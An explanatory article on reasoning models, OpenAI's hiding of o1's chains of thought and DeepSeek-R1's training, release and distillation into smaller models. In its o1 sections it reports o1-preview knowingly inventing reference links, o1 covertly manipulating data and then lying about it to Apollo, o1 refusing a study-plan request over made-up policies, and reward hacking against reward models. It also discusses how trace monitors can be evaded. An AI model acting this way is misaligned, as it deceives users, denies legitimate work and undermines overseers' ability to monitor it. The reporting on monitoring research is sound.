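# Open-weight reasoning models and the copying of chains of thought into other models

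## Reasoning models, chains of thought and distillation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers a question. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A model trained on another model's written reasoning usually becomes much better at reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with its reasoning fully visible. By 2026, American companies were accusing competitors of copying their closed models.

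Language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A model can rarely solve a hard problem in a single step. If it first writes down intermediate results, each becomes part of the input for the next, and the computation can take thousands of steps. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer, is its chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace or simply a trace. The raw trace is that text exactly as the model wrote it. A trace summary is a shorter account, written by a model, that a provider shows to users instead of the raw trace.

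*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes DeepSeek's model, includes an example of the model's reasoning trace. The problem is to find the only whole number n for which a certain minimum sum is also a whole number. The model starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus, gets a formula, writes that this seems too simple, rechecks its steps and then tries n = 12 in the formula. The trace is followed by a clean textbook solution that leaves out the doubts.

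### Two routes to long traces

Language models wrote out their reasoning before reasoning models existed. In 2022 researchers found that language models do better at arithmetic and logic when the prompt contains worked examples, or just the line "Let's think step by step". Developers soon also trained models on step-by-step solutions, some written by people and some by large models for small models to learn from. Most of these solutions were short and went straight from question to answer. DeepSeek's researchers objected that human-written solutions are hard to produce in quantity, and that a model that imitates them can get no better than the people who wrote them.

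Reinforcement learning avoids the need for examples. The developer starts from a base model, meaning the model about to receive reasoning training, whether or not someone has already tuned it to follow instructions. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests. In DeepSeek's version the model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It earned a reward for a correct answer and a reward for keeping to the format. Nothing in the reward depended on what the reasoning contained. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training procedure scored attempt *i* against the rest of its group:

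$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct, so that a correct attempt's reward is 1 higher than a wrong one's. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. DeepSeek did not reward length, but the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training and included more checking and more changes of approach.

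The formula also implies that the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean. A base model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it better at that problem.

The other route is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects questions with traces and answers written by a teacher model, and trains the base model to reproduce the traces and answers token by token. Reinforcement learning gives only one number for a whole attempt, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out, while fine-tuning gives a target at every token. That makes fine-tuning quick, but the student is trained on another model's text rather than its own attempts.

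Many developers train a model on traces first and then use reinforcement learning, but they disagree about how much the first stage matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, treats traces from another model as an efficient way to get a model started and credits the large gains to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero supports this argument. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no traces to imitate, and it reasoned well, although its own traces were hard to read and mixed languages. A developer without a teacher model can also sample many attempts from its own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those, which takes more computing. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, likewise places distillation at the start of a long process and expects its share of the final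 performance to keep falling, but calls it a key step in seeding reasoning behaviour. Only *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that a developer could do without another model's traces, though less efficiently.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The word "distillation" comes from an earlier technique, which used more than text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small, fast one. They observed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, it assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", and those ratios reflect how the network generalises. An ordinary label ("car") contains none of this information.

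So they trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. With two classes whose scores are 10 and 0, the second has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at T = 1 and about 12 in 100 at T = 5, which is large enough to affect training. With $p_i$ for the teacher's softened probabilities and $q_i$ for the student's at the same temperature, the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

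$$L = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; \lambda \log q_y$$

The last term trains the student to predict the correct label *y*. It uses temperature 1 and usually has a small weight λ. The factor T² keeps the two terms in proportion when T changes.

Hinton and his co-authors trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the usual way, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training set. After they corrected one bias term, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

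### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to models that write, in their case translation systems. One version applies the 2015 loss at every word: the student matches the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary, 50,000 words in their English–German experiments. The other version works on whole sentences. If *s* is the source text, *t* a possible output, *q* the teacher's distribution and *p* the student's, the loss is

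$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t} q(t \mid s)\,\log p(t \mid s)$$

This sum can't be computed because it runs over every possible sentence. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term. They had the teacher translate each training sentence, kept its highest-scoring output and trained the student on that as if it were an ordinary example. In one language pair, the chosen output held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, the student did better on English to German than one trained by word-level matching, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

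A footnote in their paper contains the reason that text can suffice. The sum above is an average of −log *p*(*t* | *s*) over outputs drawn from the teacher, and anyone who can draw outputs can estimate an average. The same quantity also splits in two:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

*H*(*q*) is the randomness in the teacher's writing, which the student cannot change. The second term measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they agree. Lowering the loss on sampled text therefore moves the student toward the teacher's full distribution, even though the student's developer never sees the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher continues a passage with "so" 70% of the time, about 70% of the sampled continuations will start with "so". Reading the probabilities directly would give the exact figure, while sampling gives an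 estimate that gets more accurate with more text.

For reasoning models the text is the trace followed by the answer. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the loss over *n* questions as a plain sum of −log *p*(next token):

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{|r_i|} \log p\,(r_{i,j} \mid x_i,\, r_{i,<j})$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $r_i$ the trace plus answer, and $r_{i,<j}$ everything in it before token *j*. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training changes the student most where the teacher's next move surprises it. In practice developers also select. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones, and a student trained on such a set imitates its teacher's successes,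 leaving out the failures.

### One problem, three texts

An invented example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The table shows what a student might receive, with each word, number and symbol counted as one token. Real tokenisers count a little differently.

| What the teacher's provider returns | Text | Tokens | Tokens with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
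| Answer alone | The answer is 47. | 5 | 5 |
| Trace summary | I count the multiples of each number and then correct for the ones that appear in both lists. | 19 | 24 |
| Raw trace | Multiples of 3 up to 100: 33. Multiples of 5: 20. Together 53. Wait, 15 is in both lists, so I have counted some numbers twice. Multiples of 15: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. That is 6. 53 − 6 = 47. Check on a smaller case, 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 makes 7, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Good. | 97 | 102 |

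The student learns from the answer alone only that 47 follows this question, which helps little with the next one. The summary names the method but doesn't carry it out. Only the trace contains the wrong total of 53, the word "Wait", the correction and the test on a smaller case, and a student that has to predict "Wait" after a plausible wrong total practices catching errors. The ratio of 102 to 5 still overstates the difference in what there is to learn, because parts of the trace are easy to predict. After "15, 30, 45", for example, the next number adds almost nothing to the loss.

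*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that R1's traces in the public dataset OpenThoughts-114k average 6,130.6 tokens. For GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, the summaries of its hidden traces had a median length of about 592 tokens and were typically about a quarter as long as the traces themselves.

### The objection that an API rules out distillation

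Most users reach a closed model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send questions and receive outputs. One objection to the copying accusations in June 2026 was that distillation through an API is impossible, because distillation requires the teacher's probabilities and the API returns only text.

The premise about APIs is largely right for reasoning models. Microsoft's documentation, in a 2025 version, lists token probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support, so customers cannot use the 2015 method on them. The text method is unaffected. Ma and colleagues describe it as effective with only the ability to query the teacher, and Kim and Rush were already calling it knowledge distillation in 2016. DeepSeek used plain text to distill R1 into smaller models, as Hugging Face notes, although it owned the teacher and could have read every probability.

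The remaining objection is about vocabulary. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* traces "distillation" to the technical teacher–student literature and observes that people now use it for almost any training on a stronger model's outputs. The Institute for Law & AI describes the same broader usage, and the methods it discusses include using a frontier model as a judge during reinforcement learning. If the word is reserved for probability matching, nobody distils a closed reasoning model through such an API, but the student still improves.

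### Three kinds of access

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | Raw trace | Full probabilities | What an outsider can train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | yes | yes | probabilities, or traces and answers |
| API showing raw traces | yes | generally no | traces and answers |
| API showing summaries | no | generally no | summaries and answers |

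An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Anyone running it can read its full chains of thought and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. However, the simple form of probability matching requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, while a student can be trained on text from any model.

DeepSeek's own API belongs in the middle row because, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the model outputs its chain of thought before the final answer. OpenAI appears in two rows, one for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and one for its hosted models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on gpt-oss's raw chains of thought and adds that the hosted models will not offer this feature for now.

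For those hosted models, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes summaries on request and a count of the hidden tokens. In its sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer cannot read. Google also offers summaries of the model's raw thoughts, according to *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic's *Thinking* has the most explicit rules. It states that no setting returns the raw trace and that a different model from the one the customer is using writes the summary. Anthropic's newer models provide the summary only if the customer asks for it, but Anthropic charges for the full hidden trace.

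Providers can change how much of a product line's reasoning users see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Summaries are much less useful for copying a model's reasoning, because a student model trained on them learns to write summaries. Lambert thinks that data collected without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

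## September 2024: OpenAI hides the reasoning of o1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included results for the full o1, which came out in December. OpenAI attributed the models' ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought and disclosed almost nothing else about the training.

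The clearest result was on AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average (9.3% according to an appendix to the announcement), and o1 solved 74%. o1 reached 83% with 64 attempts at each problem and a vote among the answers. o1-preview, the model that customers could use on the day of the announcement, solved 44.6%.

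Two graphs in the announcement mattered more than any single score. They plot o1's AIME accuracy against the computing used for reinforcement learning and against the computing used to answer. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the amount of computing. The second graph showed that a developer could get better answers from a finished model by letting it write a longer trace.

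OpenAI published some of o1-preview's traces in the announcement, including its work on a crossword and on the acidity of a solution. Customers could not read the traces for their own questions. ChatGPT showed a summary of the trace, and the API returned the answer with a count of the hidden tokens.

### OpenAI's reasons

The announcement has a section called "Hiding the Chains of Thought", which gives three reasons for doing so: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. OpenAI explains only the last. User experience is a weak reason, because ChatGPT could have kept a long trace collapsed until someone wanted to read it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on reasoning it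 had paid for. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages, and it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in the answer to partly make up for them.

OpenAI's monitoring argument is that a developer can read a model's traces for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI cannot train the traces to comply with its content policies or to please users. Traces without that training may contain text that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, so it hides them from users.

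The ban on training matters because a model penalized for bad-looking traces could avoid the penalty by leaving a plan out of its trace and still carrying it out. OpenAI tested this risk in experiments in 2025.

### Does the monitoring argument hold?

The argument assumes that traces are legible and faithful, meaning that people can understand them and that they report what led to the answer. In the September *o1 System Card*, a report on the models' safety tests, OpenAI (2024) called faithfulness an open research question. But OpenAI also tested monitoring by prompting GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 of o1-preview's traces and answers, all written in response to synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 811 (0.79%). In 389 of those cases, the trace contained evidence that o1-preview had information that its answer was wrong.

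In one of the examples, a user discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. According to the trace, the model could not retrieve real web addresses and "should format plausible ones". The model then listed invented links in its answer with no warning. Someone who read only the answer could have discovered that the links were dead, but not that the model had made them up on purpose.

It is harder to tell how much deception the monitor missed. On a small validation set it was right 92% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have flagged about 8,000 of the 102,443 responses, but it flagged only 811. So either most of its errors were missed deception, or the validation examples were harder than ordinary prompts. About half of the 811 flagged responses were unintentional errors or harmless oddities, such as a truncated answer.

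The rule against training policy compliance into traces makes sense for monitoring, but OpenAI did shape what o1 wrote in them. According to the same announcement, it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, a method OpenAI (2024) calls deliberative alignment in the December version of the system card. This is compatible with the rule on traces if OpenAI taught o1 to consult the safety rules and never penalised a trace for its contents. Even then, the trace is not quite the "unaltered" text that the argument for monitoring requires. In the December trial, the monitor flagged 180 of o1's responses, and 91 of these involved policies that o1 had made up. In one, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application, reasoning that this would be cheating and comparing it to doping.

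Outsiders disagreed about what the training rewarded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward that depended only on the final answer. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, describes a reward that also covered desired reasoning steps. OpenAI promised only not to train the traces for policy compliance or user preferences, which does not rule out other rewards.

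Unconstrained reasoning traces could plausibly contain unsuitable text. For example, a model about to refuse a request for a poison might first write out how to make it. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened in the raw traces. It did report that in one test, 0.06% of responses had disallowed content in the summary of the reasoning but not in the answer.

The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion that every trace should be hidden. Showing a trace does not require training it to be presentable. OpenAI trained o1's summariser to avoid disallowed content, so it could leave the trace as it was. It could also have run a filter over each trace, shown the clean ones in full and summarised the others. Most traces about algebra, for example, would have passed. The filter would make mistakes, and users would notice which subjects lost their traces, but neither problem calls for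 hiding every trace.

A better argument for hiding the reasoning is that, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out, there is no pressure to make it look good if users never see it. Customers who read strange or offensive traces would complain, and a company might respond by training the model to produce more acceptable ones. That is a real risk, though a public commitment not to do so would also reduce it.

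### Who should be able to read a trace

The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI did not train the traces to comply with its policies. Of the two motives, only competitive advantage explains why OpenAI also hid harmless traces about mathematics, which are among the most useful for training a competing model. The two motives also lead to different predictions about access.

| Reader | If the aim is oversight | If the aim is to protect the business | What happened with o1 |
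|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | raw traces, since more readers find more problems | few readers, under strict contracts | one auditor tested o1 without its traces |
| Researchers | raw traces, at least under an agreement | no traces, since many researchers train models | token counts and summaries |
| Paying users | filtered traces or summaries | nothing that helps to train a model | token counts and summaries |

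The auditor, Apollo Research, tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers or users do not share. According to the December system card, Apollo had no access to o1's hidden traces and instead prompted the model for short summaries of its reasoning. These summaries were a poor substitute because o1 did not always describe its own actions truthfully. In one test it secretly manipulated data in 19% of cases, and when Apollo asked about it afterwards, it denied the manipulation or gave a false explanation 99% of the time. Apollo recommended monitoring traces for scheming in high-stakes uses, which OpenAI could do but Apollo could not. The September card describes Apollo examining the reasoning in o1-preview's chain of thought, so Apollo may have had more access then.

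Keeping traces from an auditor is hard to justify as a way of protecting oversight, and a confidentiality agreement could have dealt with most of the commercial risk. But OpenAI built a monitor and published what it found, including results that reflected badly on the model, so the safety motive was at least partly real.

OpenAI also acted against users who tried to extract the traces. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, drew on reporting by Ars Technica about warning emails that accused ChatGPT users of trying to circumvent safeguards and threatened them with loss of access to the model. Some users thought the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, while others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. Either motive for hiding the traces could explain the emails, because a raw trace is both unfiltered text and training data. Landymore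 worried about red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, and argued that the policy concentrated responsibility for safety in OpenAI.

### Paying for unreadable text

Much of the criticism in September came from customers. OpenAI charged for hidden reasoning tokens at the output price, which was $60 per million tokens for o1-preview, compared with $15 for GPT-4o. It suggested setting aside about 25,000 tokens for reasoning. A question that used all of them would cost $1.50 before the model began its answer. Customers could not check whether the reasoning they had paid for was careful or repetitive, or look for the step that led to a wrong answer.

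Willison called the policy "a big step backwards" for developers who build on language models and need to know how a complex prompt produced its result. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* called the o1 models less transparent than their predecessors and said this might make them less valuable in some applications. Older models, when asked to think step by step, had written out their steps for the user to read.

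Researchers studying o1 could not read its chains of thought. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) instead used the number of tokens in each hidden trace, which showed how long o1-preview had reasoned. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, the number of hidden tokens grew with the number of possible solutions, which suggests that o1 took more steps on harder puzzles. The researchers also read o1's summaries in ChatGPT to find out what those steps were, but they could not clearly understand how o1 solved the complex puzzles from entries such as "Piecing together clues" and "Revisiting clues".

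### Reproducing o1 without its traces

By December 2024, *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce o1 for programming, listed fifteen other projects inspired by o1. The simplest used prompts, such as g1, which told an existing model to reflect on its work and propose several solutions, and Thinking Claude, which did much the same with more detailed instructions. Their output looked like reasoning, but neither project had tested its prompts on reasoning benchmarks, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of the attempts.

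In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried to create substitutes for o1's hidden reasoning. For each problem, they searched through possible solution steps to build a tree with correct and incorrect branches. They turned the tree into a text that follows some wrong branches, backtracks and finally reaches the right answer, with comments by a language model on what had gone wrong. Small mathematics models fine-tuned on 327 of these texts scored about 8 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, than the same models trained on direct solutions.

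This was good evidence that a student model can learn from errors and corrections in its training text, even from a few hundred examples, but much weaker evidence about o1. Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most crucial component of OpenAI's technology, but acknowledged that even o1's complete outputs were unknown. They had no real o1 trace to compare with their own, and they did not aim to match o1's performance.

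In November the same group published a second part with a much more direct method. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, got long worked solutions from an o1 model through the API and fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on tens of thousands of them. They withheld some details of the method, citing OpenAI's terms of use. The results on 30 AIME problems and on MATH500 were:

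| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Student | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

Huang and colleagues presented this result as surpassing o1-preview, but the lead on AIME was a single problem, and chance can move a score on 30 problems by two or three. They also called the student a distilled o1-mini, though it solved far fewer AIME problems than o1-mini did. The comparison left out the student's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which was already strong at mathematics, so it is unclear how much of the score came from o1's text. The experiment did show that a fairly simple procedure, without reinforcement learning or access to raw traces, could produce a model in the same range as o1-preview on these tests. How well summaries and other visible text can replace a raw trace became a separate research question in 2026.

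Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a general-purpose model on 10,750 mathematics examples from o1, in English and Chinese. Although the examples had nothing to do with safety or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's mistakes), the model's score on one safety test fell from 92% to 86.5%, and its score on a sycophancy test improved from 89.7% to 92.7%.

Their larger complaint was that other teams were widely using distillation from o1 without disclosing it, which made it hard to know who had found a way to train a reasoning model and who had simply trained on o1's outputs. Alibaba's QwQ, Moonshot's k0-math and an early version of DeepSeek's R1 were all available or announced by December, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* left them out of its comparison because the developers had not disclosed their techniques.

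## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 is released with its reasoning visible

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams, compared with 79.2% for the full o1. R1 showed its whole reasoning trace, and anyone could download its weights and train other models on its output. DeepSeek described how it trained the model in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* and gave more detail in the supplement to the version that Nature published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

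### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It then trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero. During that training, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January paper (77.9% in the later version). Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" also became five to seven times as frequent.

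R1-Zero had no traces to imitate at this stage, but V3-Base's pre-training data already contained plenty of worked reasoning. The data was rich in mathematics and code, according to the Nature supplement, and included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. DeepSeek thinks this data enabled V3-Base to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

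DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, but used R1-Zero to write training examples for it. DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning questions, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each, and kept the readable ones that reached the right answer. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek calls these examples cold-start data because they give the model a starting point for reinforcement learning.

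DeepSeek did the rewriting mainly for commercial reasons, having found that users prefer reasoning in the first person. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. R1's published traces are raw in that nobody edits them after the model writes them, but DeepSeek had trained the model to write for readers.

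After fine-tuning V3-Base on the cold-start data, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It added a reward for keeping the trace in one language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, the traces stayed in one language, but the programming score fell slightly. DeepSeek planned to show the traces and trained them for readability, whereas OpenAI had promised not to train o1's traces to please users.

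The resulting model then generated most of a new training set of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set. A final round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning questions with 66,000 general ones. Reward models, which are trained to score answers, scored the answers to the general questions for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek limited training on these scores to a few hundred steps because a model can learn to exploit the reward models. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

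*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each step, including on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's when both respond to ordinary requests.

| Model after | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% |
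| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% |

The readable cold-start model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The final round mainly made R1 a better assistant and added less than two points on AIME. The model that scored 78.1% was V3-Base fine-tuned on written examples, without reinforcement learning, and it already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. This fine-tuning copied reasoning from one DeepSeek model to another before anyone outside the company copied R1's.

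### The 800,000 examples

For the reasoning part, DeepSeek kept only the model's correct responses, a method called rejection sampling. A program checked the answers where it could. For other questions, DeepSeek used V3, its general-purpose chat model, to judge whether the model's answer matched the reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs, or code blocks, which left about 600,000 examples.

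The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. Many came from the data DeepSeek had used to train V3. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, and human annotators checked the output. The instructions asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and attention to the user's unstated needs. Greetings such as "hello" got no chain of thought.

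The supplement breaks the set down by subject:

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The four reasoning subjects add up to about 627,000 examples rather than 600,000, probably because the table counts some software engineering examples as code. The whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens long. Mathematics and code make up 92% of it, and very little of it is science.

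DeepSeek says making the set took 5,000 GPU hours, which cost $10,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, or a little over one cent per example. At the same rate, R1-Zero cost $202,000 and the rest of R1's training cost $82,000, bringing the total, including the set, to $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek had also spent roughly $6 million on the base model. These figures cover computing but not salaries or annotators.

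### Six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 examples. It trained each model on the set two or three times. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the models substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
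|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
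| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 53.8% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters. GPQA Diamond consists of hard multiple-choice science questions with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The three largest students beat o1-mini on both mathematics tests. The 32B student had a lower rating than o1-mini on Codeforces, a programming contest site (1,691 to 1,820), although *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article, reported that it beat o1-mini on every benchmark.

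Mathematics transferred best. The 1.5B student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a far larger model, but did much worse on science questions and programming. A small model can apparently learn from traces how to work through an algebra problem and check the result, but it can't learn much missing chemistry from them. The starting model also mattered. The 14B Qwen student matched the 70B Llama student on AIME and scored six points lower on science.

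According to the supplement, the reasoning traces used to train these models came from an intermediate version of R1, taken after its first stage of reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek usually describes the models as students of R1 itself. The 32B student scored 72.6% on AIME, close to the 74.0% of this intermediate teacher, which has about twenty times as many parameters. The student was further behind on science (62.1% against 70.7%) and programming (57.2% against 63.5%).

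The published comparison omits the students' scores before distillation. GPT-4o's score is a poor substitute for these, particularly for the two students that started as specialised mathematics models. The nearest figure in the supplement is the 7.9% of AIME problems solved by Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model from the previous Qwen generation. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B started near that level, most of its 55.5% score after distillation came from training on the traces.

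### Reinforcement learning against distillation at 32B

DeepSeek then tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, programming and science questions, for more than 10,000 steps. The model reached 47.0% on AIME, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size. The distilled student built on the same base model reached 72.6%, a difference of nearly eight problems out of 30. It also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, seven on GPQA Diamond and three on MATH500.

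DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while reinforcement learning on the smaller model needs enormous computing power and may still do worse. It also concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The difference in scores is large enough to support the claim about quality. The claim about cost is harder to check because DeepSeek did not publish what either run cost. Each step of the reinforcement learning used 512 attempts, so the model generated more than five million attempts in total. If they averaged 5,355 tokens, like the distillation examples, the model generated about 27 billion tokens and then trained on them. The distilled model trained on 9 to 13 billion tokens and did not have to generate any. On that assumption, distillation was several times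 cheaper, but the distilled model's large lead in quality is the more striking result.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek had to train V3-Base and R1 before it could distill the 32B student. Distillation was cheaper for developers who came after DeepSeek, but it did not help those who wanted to surpass every available teacher.

Reinforcement learning works even less reliably on smaller models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7B model and a 16B model made no useful progress on AIME, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which was already strong in mathematics, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps. This fits the requirement that a base model sometimes solve a problem before reinforcement learning can help. Distillation avoids that requirement because the model learns from traces of successful attempts, which is why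 it gave even a 1.5B model useful reasoning ability.

### What the release permitted

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and all six students. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2025) told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" R1 came under the MIT License, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification. The model card, *DeepSeek-R1*, explicitly includes distillation to train other language models among the permitted uses. It also lists the original Llama and Qwen licences for the students built from those models.

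According to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek also changed its user agreement to allow training on the outputs of its online products, so people could train on R1's outputs without downloading the model. Its API returned the chain of thought and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. At DeepSeek's price, 4.3 billion tokens of R1's output cost about $9,400, plus the cost of any wrong answers the buyer threw away.

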